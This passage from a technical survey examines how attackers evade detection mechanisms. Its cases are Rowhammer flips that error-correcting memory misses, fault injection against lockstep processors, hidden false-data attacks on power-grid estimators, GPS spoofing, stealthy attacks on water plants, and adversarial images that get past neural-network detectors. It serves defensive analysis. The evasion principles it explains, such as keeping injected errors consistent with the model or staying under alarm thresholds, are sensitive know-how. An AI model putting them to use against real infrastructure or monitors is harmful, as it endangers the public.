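For the full attack, Kamadan and colleagues assumed an attacker who can run programs on the server without administrator rights. They left error correction and all other settings at their defaults, so an uncorrectable error would crash the machine. On an idle server, they produced a visible bit flip after about 2.5 hours on average, and none of the ten runs caused a crash. They also altered a public key in memory so that the server accepted digital signatures the original key would have rejected. With another workload running, the average time to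 a visible flip rose to 10.4 hours, and five of the ten runs ended in a crash.

These runs used one type of module, and the study covers one memory manufacturer and two processor generations. Other manufacturers probably use different circuits to protect against Rowhammer, and other processors may use different error-correcting codes. The results show that an attacker can cause errors that a mechanism in commercial use doesn't detect, but they don't give a success rate for servers in general.

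### Detection that comes too late

A similar attack now works on graphics processors. NVIDIA had recommended error correction as the main defence against Rowhammer on its workstation models, which was enough while attacks produced few bit flips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced up to 500 times as many flips per gigabyte as the best earlier attack. At that density, two or three flips sometimes fall within the 16 bytes that one code protects.

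The team tested one processor, an A6000, with error correction switched on. Across four sections of its memory, the error-correcting code detected 94 errors that it couldn't repair and silently miscorrected one. It detected 98.9 per cent of the errors beyond repair, just under the 99 per cent that IEC calls high coverage. The team needed only the one silent error to take full control of the host computer.

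After the hardware detected an error, programs could go on using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stopped them. The team judged 26 of the 94 detected errors suitable for an attack within that time. If those 26 are not counted as detected, coverage falls from 98.9 to about 72 per cent. A motor might tolerate a wrong command for 10 milliseconds, but in that time an attacker's program can change data elsewhere in the computer, and stopping the program doesn't undo the change.

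Kamadan and colleagues describe several ways to stop attackers from causing bit flips that the code misses. Software can keep different users' data out of neighbouring rows, and some proposed circuits for tracking heavily used rows come with a mathematical proof of protection. Another proposal, CSI:Rowhammer, replaces the usual code with a cryptographic hash that can repair any single flip and detects any larger number with a calculable probability. A message authentication code makes the same change to a PROFIsafe checksum. None of the hardware proposals can protect memory already in use.

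### Two cores that agree on the wrong answer

Lockstep fails when both cores produce the same wrong result. *SafeLS* (Sarraseca, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023), which adds lockstep to an existing processor design, describes the usual precaution of running one core slightly behind the other. If the second core is two steps behind, a voltage dip that disturbs the first at step 102 reaches the second at step 100, so the two errors will differ and the comparator will detect the mismatch.

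The delay protects against a single accidental disturbance. An attacker who knows the delay could aim a laser at the first core and then, two steps later, at the second, so that both go wrong at step 102. Schaumont's *Software Fault Resistance is Futile* describes the same weakness in programs that repeat a calculation and compare the answers. The check fails if the attacker puts an identical fault into each repetition.

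It may be easier to attack something the cores share, because one fault is then enough. Both cores usually sit on the same piece of silicon, which, according to Electronic Specifier's *Safety-critical MCUs*, makes common-cause faults more important. They may also read the same settings. If a fault changes a setting before either core reads it, both cores act on the same wrong value and agree at every step, so even a working comparator detects no error.

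Wiersma and Pareja, in *Safety ≠ Security* (2017), tested whether such mechanisms stop deliberate faults in two modern microcontrollers rated ASIL D, the most demanding level in ISO 26262. In one set-up they studied how the chips responded to injected faults, and in another they attacked the debugging interface. Engineers use this interface to read memory and control the program during development, and manufacturers usually lock it before sale. Each set-up took about a week to prepare, but once they had found the right equipment settings, they could repeat an attack in less than an hour. They concluded that the mechanisms required for ASIL D don't protect adequately against fault injection and that chips need additional countermeasures.

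According to the summary of a 2017 talk by Pareja and Wiersma, the ASIL D requirements don't mention security, but people commonly thought that lockstep would also prevent fault injection. Pareja and Wiersma found that it didn't, and they unlocked the debugging interface of one ASIL D chip. According to Pozzobon (2023), they attacked the system that loads the device's configuration. If a part of the chip outside the two cores decides whether to unlock the interface, comparing the cores can't reveal a wrong decision.

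The chips' coverage figures may still be correct for random faults. Espinosa, Hernandez and Abella point out in *Modeling RTL Fault Models Behavior* that assessments of chips at a high level of abstraction inject single faults, and that the results are therefore incomplete.

### Later evidence on processors

Later research on car electronics has often bypassed the main computation. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) examines ten published attacks on automotive components, seven of which involved a mechanism for debugging, programming, starting, diagnosing or updating the device. Slides from the Troopers security conference describe fault injection on the microcontroller of a gateway unit, which connects a car's internal networks. These studies add evidence that attackers can induce faults in production hardware, but most provide little information about how often a lockstep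 comparator catches them. Breier and Hou still conclude that functional safety mechanisms don't resist attacks by themselves.

Better results are possible when designers state which faults they mean to resist. *SYNFI* (Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that checks a chip's circuit before manufacture. The designer specifies how many faults can occur together, where they can occur and what they do. The tool uses a logic solver to determine whether any such faults would change the output without raising an alarm. The team applied it to OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, and confirmed that its lockstep detects a fault in the program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. They also found that a single fault could break the chip's unprotected encryption block, so they added countermeasures and checked the block again.

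If the solver finds no undetected fault, worst-case coverage is 100 per cent for the faults in the specification. It may still be zero for an attacker who can add one more fault, for example in the wire that carries the comparator's alarm. Designers have often planned for one fault at a time, because several precisely timed faults seemed impractical. Abdellatif and Hériveaux found that a commercial security chip, the DS28C36, resisted single laser faults, so they turned to two.

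### The access that these attacks need

The common objection that an attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine or touch the chip is weaker for memory attacks on machines that strangers can use. ECCploit works through an ordinary remote login, although developing it required physical access to similar equipment to study the error-correcting code. On a cloud provider's computers, a stranger can get the access needed to run programs for the rental fee.

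A brake controller that runs only the manufacturer's software is much harder to reach, because the attacker would first have to break in by another route. Memory faults could then help the attacker move from a minor program, such as a media player, to a safety function on the same computer, but only if that computer's memory is susceptible. Breier and Hou note that researchers have mostly demonstrated software-induced faults on platforms other than automotive microcontrollers.

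Physical attacks are cheap. Breier and Hou estimate that equipment for disturbing a chip's voltage costs tens of US dollars, and equipment for electromagnetic pulses a few hundred. Getting time alone with the chip is harder. A person who wants to injure a particular driver and has an hour with the car could just damage the brakes, so the objection is convincing in that case.

The objection is weaker when the attacker owns the car. An owner has unlimited time and may want to defeat a speed limiter or disable a safety monitor, which puts other road users at risk. An attacker can also buy a spare control unit and work on it in a laboratory. Wiersma and Pareja reply that the firmware or keys from one chip can help to prepare a remote attack. Extracting a key once may give access to every car of a model if they all share it. If each car has its own key, the attacker gets only the firmware and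 must still find a flaw in it.

Breier and Hou estimate that the first attacker may need weeks or months to characterise a component, while later attackers need only the published procedure and the same equipment.

### What a failed attempt costs

In the toy case with 1,000 inputs, average coverage was a good guide as long as the operators reacted to the first alarm. The test of the A6000 gives a rough idea of what happens if they react later. Suppose an attacker causes memory errors blindly and 1 in 95 of the uncorrectable errors goes undetected. That rate is uncertain because it rests on a single silent error. If the operators remove the attacker only at the tenth alarm, the attacker's chance of success is about 10 per cent. If the machine restarts each time and nobody investigates, the attacker will eventually succeed. Lin and colleagues caused about one detected error an hour, and they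 cite an average recovery time of 0.3 hours for cloud systems. At those rates, success would take about five days on average.

A careful attacker avoids most of these alarms by testing one bit at a time. Lin and colleagues needed four days to find suitable bits on the A6000 without triggering uncorrectable errors, but the attack then took less than two minutes. The search must be done on the target because the vulnerable bits differ between memory modules. It also leaves traces; in tests by Kamadan and colleagues, the server logged the errors it corrected, so an administrator watching the logs could have noticed the attack. Error correction may therefore be more useful for revealing the search than for stopping the final flips, if someone treats a burst of corrected errors as a warning.

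On a laboratory bench, the attacker can restart the chip after each alarm and try again. If an attempt takes one second and 1 in 1,000 succeeds, the average wait is about 17 minutes. If the chip disabled itself permanently after ten alarms, and every failed attempt raised an alarm, the attacker's chance of success would fall to about 1 per cent. But the same rule could put a car out of service after ten harmless disturbances, so a designer concerned with reliability has a reason to let the chip restart.

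An attacker can also aim to cause resets. A single detected error stops every program on the graphics processors that Lin and colleagues tested, and they estimate that repeated attacks would make a cloud machine unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day. A factory machine can usually stop safely while its controller restarts, but an aircraft in flight can't. An attacker who can force its flight computer to reset may therefore cause harm even if the detector catches every fault.

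## Consistency checks on redundant sensors in power grids and satellite navigation

Power grid control rooms and navigation receivers check whether their measurements agree, much as a lockstep comparator checks whether two processors agree. They collect more readings than they need, calculate the state of the system that best fits those readings, and raise an alarm if the fit is poor. This works well when one sensor fails, because its reading doesn't fit the others, but an attacker who can change several readings can make them consistent with a false state.

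### How the residual test works

Suppose three sensors measure the same temperature and read 10.0, 10.1 and 9.9 degrees. Each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. The method of least squares picks the estimate that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the readings and the estimate. For three equally accurate sensors, that estimate is the average, 10.0 degrees.

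A residual is the difference between a reading and the value the estimate predicts for it. Here the residuals are 0, 0.1 and −0.1. To test them, the engineer divides each by 0.1, squares the results and adds them, which gives 2. Noise alone pushes this total above 5.99 in 5 per cent of cases, so an engineer who accepts that rate of false alarms sets the threshold at 5.99.

| Change to the readings | Readings | Estimate | Test total | Result |
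|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 10.0 | 2 | Accepted |
| 5 added to one | 15.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 11.7 | 1,669 | Alarm |
| 5 added to two | 15.0, 15.1, 9.9 | 13.3 | 1,769 | Alarm |
| 5 added to all three | 15.0, 15.1, 14.9 | 15.0 | 2 | Accepted |

Adding 5 to all three readings raises the estimate by 5 and leaves every residual unchanged, so the test gives the same result as it would if the temperature had really risen by 5.

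Adding 5 to two of the three readings sets off the alarm, but the largest residual then belongs to the third sensor, whose reading is correct. A common procedure discards the reading with the largest residual and runs the test again. Here it would discard the only correct reading, and the two false ones would then pass with an estimate of 15.05.

### Hidden attacks on a power grid

A grid's control centre uses the same method on a larger scale. Its meters measure the power that enters or leaves the network at each bus, a point where lines meet, and the power that flows along each line. From these readings, software estimates the voltage angles at the buses, which operators need in order to judge, for example, whether the grid could survive the loss of a generator. In the simplest model,

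z = Hx + e

where z is the list of m meter readings, x the list of n unknown angles and e the measurement noise. The matrix H has m rows and n columns and describes how each reading depends on each unknown. For the three temperature sensors, H is a column of three ones. The least-squares estimate is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W gives more weight to the more precise meters. The software raises an alarm if the residual, z − Hx̂, is larger than a threshold.

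Power engineers knew that several bad readings could be related to one another, and they had developed ways to find them. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, pointed out that all these methods still relied on the size of the residual to detect that something was wrong. An attacker who adds a list of errors a to the readings escapes detection whenever

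a = Hc

for some list of numbers c. The proof takes two steps. Adding Hc to the readings shifts the estimate from x̂ to x̂ + c, so the predicted readings shift by Hc as well. The actual and predicted readings have then moved by the same amount, and the residual is unchanged. Because c can be anything, the attacker can introduce an error of any size.

The blind region therefore contains a subspace with as many dimensions as there are unknowns. In the three-sensor example, this subspace is the line on which all three errors are equal. A large error in a random direction almost never falls near that line, so the test can have very high average coverage of sensor faults but zero worst-case coverage.

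Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on five standard test grids. Four meters were enough for a hidden attack on each grid, even the largest, which has 300 buses and 1,122 meters. This is possible because the voltage angle of a bus at the end of a single line affects only four readings: the power readings at that bus and its neighbour, and the flow readings at the two ends of the line. An attacker who changes those four consistently doesn't need to change any others.

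An attacker who can't choose the meters has a harder task. With a random 30 per cent of the meters, an attacker could mount a hidden attack about 60 per cent of the time on the 300-bus grid and about 10 per cent on a 118-bus grid. Producing a particular error is also harder than producing any error. Setting one chosen unknown on the 300-bus grid to a chosen false value took up to 27 meters.

These figures assume that the attacker knows H, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is a strong requirement. H depends on which lines are in service. This changes with maintenance and breakdowns, and utilities normally keep the information inside their control centres. Many meters are in protected substations, and experienced operators might notice a problem that the software does not flag.

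### Nonlinear models and the attacker's knowledge

The linear model is an approximation that becomes less accurate on large grids. In the full model of alternating current, the readings are z = h(x) + e, where h is a nonlinear function. The readings that obey the laws of physics then form a curved surface instead of a flat subspace. The residual measures the distance between the actual readings and that surface, so an attacker stays hidden by moving the readings along it.

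Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, claim that this limit is a property of the surface and doesn't depend on detailed knowledge of the system. That is true of the blind region, which exists whether or not anyone can find it. Whether an attacker can find it is a separate question, which they tested by training a neural network on past measurements. They built the general form of the power equations into the network but gave it no data about the specific grid's lines.

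Xiao and Weng ran simulations on six grids of 14 to 200 buses, with the conventional test's alarm threshold set to flag 5 per cent of honest readings. At the standard size of attack, the test flagged 4.9 per cent of altered readings, about the same share, so an alarm was almost no evidence of an attack. When they tripled the size of the attack, the test still flagged only 7.6 per cent. A detector based on machine learning did slightly worse than the conventional test.

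The attacker in these simulations doesn't need a map of the grid but does need a store of past measurements, up to 1,440 sets in the main experiments. Attacks succeeded less often as Xiao and Weng reduced that number. They argue that such data are increasingly exposed because utilities pass them to outside analytics companies. The attacker must also still be able to alter the meters, and on the 14-bus grid, the share of attacks that passed dropped sharply once the attacker controlled too few meters. Xiao and Weng's proof also assumes that the network reproduces the measurements perfectly. In practice it makes small errors, which matter more in larger attacks, so those attacks were easier to detect.

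### Protecting some of the readings

To stay hidden, an attack must change every reading that depends on the part of the state it falsifies, so it fails if the attacker cannot reach one of those readings. *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (2023) therefore treats control of all the sensors as the defender's worst case, and notes that injected data do not affect channels the defender has secured.

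In the three-sensor example, protecting one sensor is enough, because the three errors must be equal to stay hidden and the protected sensor's error is zero. With n unknowns, the operator must protect at least n readings, and the protected readings must determine the whole state by themselves. Otherwise some combination of unknowns affects only the unprotected readings, and the attacker can falsify it.

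In *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks*, Sanjab, Saad and Başar (2018) analyzed hidden attacks on a 14-bus grid with 17 measurements and 13 unknowns. The smallest hidden attack altered two measurements. Protecting three well-chosen measurements ruled out every hidden attack altering fewer than three measurements, but ruling out all hidden attacks required protecting 13.

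The table compares the three systems. Its fourth column comes from a theorem by Liu and colleagues that a hidden attack exists whenever the attacker controls more than m − n meters, no matter which ones.

| System | Readings (m) | Unknowns (n) | Readings that always suffice for a hidden attack | Smallest hidden attack found | Protected readings needed to rule out all hidden attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
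| Three sensors | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 14-bus grid (Sanjab and colleagues) | 17 | 13 | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| 300-bus grid (Liu and colleagues) | 1,122 | 300 | 823 | 4 | At least 300 |

Full protection is possible, but the residual test contributes little to it. An operator with 13 trustworthy measurements could calculate the state of the 14-bus grid from those alone and ignore the other four. The security comes from the locks and keys that protect the 13, much as a secret key protects a PROFIsafe message. In either system, a key doesn't help if someone tampers with the sending device, which in the grid is the meter.

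An operator who can't afford to protect so many meters can defend only some of the state variables. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) looks for the cheapest set of meters to protect that would rule out hidden attacks on those variables. This makes sense if only some errors would be dangerous and the operator knows in advance which ones.

### Making the attacker's model wrong

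The attack also fails if the attacker has the wrong H. In *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks*, Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2016) propose that sensors transform their readings with a secret matrix before sending them, which takes fewer resources than encrypting every measurement.

In a simple version, the second sensor doubles its reading before sending it, the third halves its reading, and the control centre reverses both steps. An attacker who adds 5 to each transmitted value produces errors of 5, 2.5 and 10 after decoding. The readings become 15.0, 12.6 and 19.9, which sets off the alarm.

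The secret in this version wouldn't last long, because an attacker who listens to the line sees about 10, 20 and 5 and can guess the factors. Miao and colleagues allow for attackers who estimate the code from the data, so they change it over time and give a rule of thumb for how long to keep each code. Xiao and Weng's results suggest that this timing matters a great deal. If a grid recorded one set of readings a minute, an attacker would collect 1,440 sets in a day, so a code that changed once a month would give the attacker plenty of time to learn it.

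Ordinary changes in a grid's layout help in the same way, but small ones may not be enough. Suppose the second temperature sensor reads 2 per cent high, and the control centre knows this but the attacker doesn't. If the attacker adds 5 to all three readings, the mismatch contributes about 0.7 to the test total, below the threshold of 5.99. If the attacker adds 50, it contributes about 66, so the test detects the attack. The attacker's uncertainty about H therefore limits the size of the error they can hide, and the limit depends on how wrong their model is relative to the sensor noise.

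### Satellite navigation

An aircraft's satellite receiver can run the same test, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). The receiver times the signals from several satellites and converts each delay into a distance. It has to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error. Four satellites are enough for a position, and a fifth lets the receiver check whether the distances are consistent. Close to an approximate position, the equations have the form z = Hx + e, where H has four columns.

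RAIM's designers specify a missed-detection probability, the chance that the receiver fails to raise an alarm when a satellite fault has pushed the position error beyond the permitted limit. Suppose a satellite in view develops a dangerous fault once in 10,000 hours and the test misses one such fault in 1,000. Undetected dangerous errors then occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour. This is the diagnostic coverage calculation again, with coverage of 99.9 per cent. The basic version assumes that only one satellite is faulty at a time. Newer versions also allow for simultaneous faults and for faults that affect a whole family of satellites, but the designers still assign each a probability.

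This calculation doesn't cover spoofing, the transmission of counterfeit satellite signals. The format of ordinary civil GPS signals is public and the signals carry no secret key, so a spoofer can work out what a receiver would pick up at another place and transmit that. The false distances differ from the true ones by Hc, where c is the displacement the spoofer wants, so the residual stays the same. For a large displacement the linear formula is no longer exact, but the complete set of signals still fits the false position, just as a hidden attack on a grid stays on the curved surface. The missed-detection probability of 1 in 1,000 may be correct for satellite faults, but the test misses a complete and consistent forgery every time, except when it happens to raise one of its usual false alarms.

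Forging only some of the signals is harder. If the receiver uses eight satellites in an ordinary arrangement, any four genuine signals determine the position, so the spoofer has to replace at least five, leaving no more than three genuine. RAIM gives some protection against a careless spoofer, because during a clumsy takeover the receiver may follow a mixture of genuine and counterfeit signals that contradict each other, and RAIM can raise an alarm.

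The defences resemble those for the grid. Europe's Galileo system lets receivers authenticate its broadcast data, which prevents a spoofer from inventing the data. But a receiver calculates its position from the signals' arrival times, which a spoofer can change by recording genuine signals and replaying them with chosen delays. A receiver with several antennas can check whether the signals come from different parts of the sky, as they should, or all from one transmitter.

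An aircraft can also compare its satellite position with inertial sensors, which track its movement without any outside signal, so a radio spoofer cannot affect them. Inertial sensors drift, however, so the monitor has to allow a disagreement that grows with time, and a spoofer can shift the satellite position slowly enough to stay within that allowance. Cars that check a camera against lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, also rely on the attacker being unable to fool both sensors.

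### Limiting the damage of an undetected attack

An attacker who can't produce a consistent set of readings can still hide a false reading within the tolerance that every detector allows for noise. In the three-sensor example, an attacker who controls only one sensor can add up to 0.24 to its reading without triggering an alarm, which moves the estimate by 0.08. An error of that size may be harmless, which suggests another way to judge a detector, by how much harm an attack can do before anyone notices it.

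In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues tested attack detection on a room-sized water treatment plant. In one stage, a pump adds acid to keep the water's pH near 7. The team built a detector that compared the pH with a simple model's prediction, and launched several attacks. The better of two versions detected all of them, which would normally count as a detection rate of 100 per cent. The team then assumed an attacker who knows the model and the alarm threshold and always stays just below that threshold. The detection rate against such an attacker is 0 per cent by definition, wherever the threshold is set, so the rate can't help an engineer choose between detectors.

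Urbina and colleagues replace it with the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time and the average time between false alarms. Lowering the detection threshold reduces this deviation but causes more false alarms, so the better detector is the one that allows a smaller deviation at the same false alarm rate.

Most earlier detectors looked at each residual separately. Urbina and colleagues found that it was better to add up the residuals over time. With r for the latest residual, their detector updates a running total S as follows:

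new S = S + |r| − δ, or 0 if that is negative

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. The allowance δ stops ordinary noise from building up.

Suppose a monitor predicts a tank's water level every second from the last reported level. If it raises an alarm only when a single residual, the difference between the reported and predicted levels, exceeds 5 millimetres, an attacker can add 5 millimetres of error every second, or 300 millimetres in a minute. Suppose the monitor instead keeps a running total of the residuals, subtracts an allowance of 1 millimetre each second, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds 5 millimetres. The attacker can then add 1 millimetre a second plus a single extra 5 millimetres, so the error after a minute is 65 millimetres.

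The team tested this approach on a real tank in the plant. The controller closes the inlet when the sensor reports a level of 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. The attacker makes the reported level rise more slowly than the real one, and causes an overflow if the real level is at least 0.3 metres higher when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres. When the detector kept a running total of the residuals and used a threshold that produced one false alarm every 170 minutes on average, no undetected attack could spill any water. A detector that checked each residual separately prevented a spill only with a very low threshold, which caused many false alarms.

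The figure of 170 minutes comes from eight hours of normal operation, so it is based on only about three false alarms. At that rate, a single tank would produce eight or nine a day. Urbina and colleagues consider that tolerable, but in a plant with a hundred such tanks, operators might soon start ignoring the alarms.

An attack on the tank has to end when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, an advantage that other processes may lack. In the acid stage, no detector could stop an attacker with unlimited time from lowering the pH below 5, where the water damages the plant's filters and pipes. This took more than five minutes with the best model, compared with less than three with the other two. The delay is useful if someone takes independent water samples every few minutes, but not if they take them once a day.

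The limit on damage also depends on what the attacker controls. In the tank experiment, the attacker falsified the level sensor, but the monitor still had the correct on/off states of the valve and the pump, and could calculate from them how fast the water should rise. Urbina and colleagues note that an attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can report readings that match the monitor's predictions while driving the plant into any state. The residual is then zero apart from noise, as it is when a = Hc, and no threshold limits the damage.

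Attacks on actuators alone were harder to hide than attacks on sensors. Urbina and colleagues simulated an attacker who manipulates a generator's control signal to push a grid's frequency away from 60 hertz. When the controller responded to accumulated error as well as current error, the frequency returned to normal, and the attacker could stay hidden only by reducing the manipulation to zero. The temporary deviation could still be large, and the researchers warn that a sudden change of more than 0.5 hertz can permanently damage generators. An engineer using this approach therefore has to decide whether the peak error or the lasting error is dangerous before calculating a limit for either.

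## Detectors of adversarial images

An engineer can write a formula for the blind region of a power grid's residual test, but nobody can list all the images that a neural network misclassifies or write a formula for them. An attacker can still find some by running a computer search for small changes to an image that alter the network's answer.

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. An altered picture usually looks the same as the original to a person. Early attempts to build classifiers that label such pictures correctly mostly failed, so several teams instead built detectors to reject the pictures.

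### How small changes add up

Suppose a classifier for 784-pixel pictures multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds up the results. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and no pixel is quite black or white. A positive total means "seven" and a negative total means "one". A picture of a one has a total of −20. An attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.03 and lowers every other pixel by 0.03. This raises the total by 784 × 0.03, or about 23.5, to 3.5, so the answer changes to "seven". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.84.

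A detector could calculate a second weighted total and raise an alarm if that total shifts noticeably. In this example, its weights match the classifier's on 588 pixels and have the opposite sign on the other 196. The attack above would move the detector's total by about 12. To avoid this, the attacker can change the 588 pixels by 0.02 each and the 196 pixels by 0.06 each. The classifier's total still moves by 23.5, but the detector's total stays the same because the effects of the two groups of pixels cancel.

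The detector makes the attack slightly more visible. Distortion, often measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, rises from 0.84 to 0.97, an increase of about 15 per cent.

Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but an attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, alter the picture slightly and repeat the calculation. To evade a detector as well, the attacker includes the detector's score in the quantity they are trying to reduce.

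### Three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker has everything, including the detector's parameters.

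One of the ten was a detector by Grosse and colleagues for handwritten digits. They retrained a classifier of the ten digits with an eleventh class, "adversarial". The table shows how it performed when Carlini and Wagner attacked it. All the attacks were targeted, meaning the attacker chose in advance which wrong digit the classifier should report.

| Attacker | Result against Grosse's detector | Average distortion | Average distortion with no detector |
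|---|---|---|---|
| Zero knowledge | Detector caught 98.5 per cent | – | 2.05 |
| Limited knowledge | Attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Perfect knowledge | Attack succeeded every time | 2.26 | 2.05 |

The detector caught 98.5 per cent of the zero-knowledge attacker's pictures, and the classifier labelled half of the rest correctly, so under 1 per cent succeeded. The perfect-knowledge attacker treated "adversarial" as one more label to avoid. If the changes were spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, the detector would have forced this attacker to change each pixel's brightness by about 8 per cent of its range instead of 7.

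Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge test shows how much protection a detector gains from being kept secret. They split the training data in half, trained one protected network on each half, and attacked the second network using only the first. The attack needed more distortion than one made with full access, but the detector added almost no distortion to the amount needed against an unprotected network. A secret key protects a PROFIsafe message because keys chosen at random are unrelated, whereas detectors trained in the same way on similar pictures tend to miss similar attacks. An attacker can therefore train a similar detector and develop the attack on that.

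### Ten detectors, one partial exception

Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors with perfect-knowledge attacks. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped noticeably only on simple pictures. Six also did much worse against a zero-knowledge attacker than their designers had believed, because the designers had tested them on weak attacks. For example, a detector that read the inner layers of a network caught 99 per cent of simple attacks. Against a stronger zero-knowledge attack, it caught 81 per cent and rejected 28 per cent of ordinary pictures.

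Some detectors relied on accidental features of the data. One used a statistical difference between ordinary and adversarial digits that came from the edges of the pictures. The edge pixels of ordinary digits are almost always black, and the usual attacks brighten them slightly, but an attacker can leave those pixels alone. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Another detector estimated how typical a picture was of its supposed class, but 80 per cent of adversarial photographs scored as more typical than the originals.

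The partial exception was a detector by Feinman and colleagues. It ran the classifier repeatedly with parts switched off at random, and rejected any picture for which the outputs varied too much. It caught 95 per cent of zero-knowledge attacks on the colour photographs. The attacker can't know which parts will be off, so the altered picture has to fool nearly all the random versions at once. Carlini and Wagner managed this 98 per cent of the time, but it took about five times as much distortion on the photographs. They called the detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken", although a person still couldn't see the changes to the photographs.

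The attackers' first perfect-knowledge attack on this detector failed, and the detector still caught 60 per cent of the altered pictures. The search made poor progress because the attackers had combined the classifier's and the detector's scores in an unsuitable way. They rewrote the quantity that the search was trying to reduce, and the attack then succeeded. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector's reported coverage against an informed attacker would have been 60 per cent.

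This is a general problem with measuring worst-case coverage by experiment. An experiment tries only some of the attacks available to an attacker, so apart from sampling error, the detection rate it measures is an upper limit on worst-case coverage. Stronger attacks lower that limit, so testing only with weak ones can make a detector look stronger than it is. Carlini and Wagner recommended that designers attack their own detectors with the strongest methods available and publish the false alarm rate along with the detection rate.

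### Tramèr's theorem

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that anyone who has a robust detector also has a robust classifier, at half the distance. Robust classifiers are well studied, so when no strong attack is available to test a detector, its claimed detection rate can be judged by comparing it with their results.

The theorem uses a measure called robust risk with detection, which is the share of pictures on which a classifier fails when an attacker may alter each picture by up to a distance e. The classifier may reject a picture instead of labeling it. It fails on a picture if it rejects or mislabels the original, or if it accepts any altered version within distance e and gives it a wrong label. The measure is an average over the original pictures, but it assumes the worst alteration of each one. A classifier can't score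 well by rejecting everything, because rejecting an original counts as a failure.

Tramèr's theorem says that if a detector has a certain robust risk at distance e, there is a classifier that never rejects anything and whose robust risk at distance e/2 is no higher. The classifier works as follows:

1. Show the picture to the detector. If the detector accepts it, give the label that the detector gives.
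2. If the detector rejects it, search all pictures within distance e/2 for one that the detector accepts, and give that picture's label.
3. If there is none, guess.

This works for any original picture on which the detector doesn't fail, as long as the attacker moves it by at most e/2. If the detector accepts the altered picture, the label is correct, because the detector never accepts a wrong label within distance e of the original. If the detector rejects it, the search will find a picture that the detector accepts, because the original is within e/2 and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different picture first, but that picture is within e/2 of the altered one and therefore within e of the original, so its label is also correct.

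As a one-dimensional example, suppose every image is a point on a line, with a cat at 0 and a dog at 10. The detector accepts points within 1 of the cat as cats and points within 1 of the dog as dogs, and rejects everything else. An attacker who can move the cat by up to 8 can't get it accepted as a dog, because the dog region starts at 9. If the attacker moves the cat by half that distance, to 4, the detector rejects the point, so the new classifier searches everything from 0 to 8. The only accepted points in that range are cats, so the classifier outputs "cat".

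This is a ball-packing argument. If no point within distance e of an original picture has a wrong label, then balls of radius e/2 around originals of different classes don't overlap, and any point inside a ball belongs to only one class. The codes in error-correcting memory rely on the same fact.

The classifier is fully specified, but nobody could run it because the search in step 2 is too large. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, each from 0 to 255. If the search allows each value to change by up to 4 in either direction, it covers 9³⁰⁷² pictures, a number with more than 2,900 digits.

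Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at e/2 can be turned into a detector robust at e, again with an impractical search. If computing time is unlimited, detection is therefore easier than classification, but only by a factor of two in distance.

### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr then applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. He added up each detector's false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary classification errors, and subtracted the total from 100 per cent to get its robust accuracy with detection. For example, a detector by Raghuram and colleagues missed at most 19 per cent of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a false alarm rate of at most 20 per cent, and its classifier mislabelled 5 per cent of ordinary pictures. Its robust accuracy with detection was therefore at least 100 − 19 − 20 − 5 = 56 per cent. By the theorem, there must be a classifier with an accuracy of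 at least 56 per cent at half the distance, but the best one known had an accuracy of 10 per cent.

The table gives four more examples. In the rows for Grosse, Lee and Roth, distance is the largest change to any pixel, as a share of the full range. In the row for Miller, it is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

| Detector | Pictures | Distance e | Accuracy implied at e/2 | Best known classifier at e/2 |
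|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | Digits | 50 per cent | At least 98 per cent | 94 per cent |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | At least 75 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 7.8 per cent | At least 81 per cent | 59 per cent |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 3.1 per cent | At least 66 per cent | 79 per cent |

The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any in existence, and in most cases far better. One claim was plainly impossible. Raghuram and colleagues had also tested their detector on digits, and allowed distortions larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom could replace a four with a genuine nine, and no detector could identify the replacement as an attack.

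None of the detector papers mentioned that its results, if correct, would be a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr concluded that either the designers had made a breakthrough without noticing or their figures were wrong. He thought wrong figures were more likely, partly because many of the detectors were simple statistical tests, and other researchers had already broken several of them.

### What the theorem leaves open

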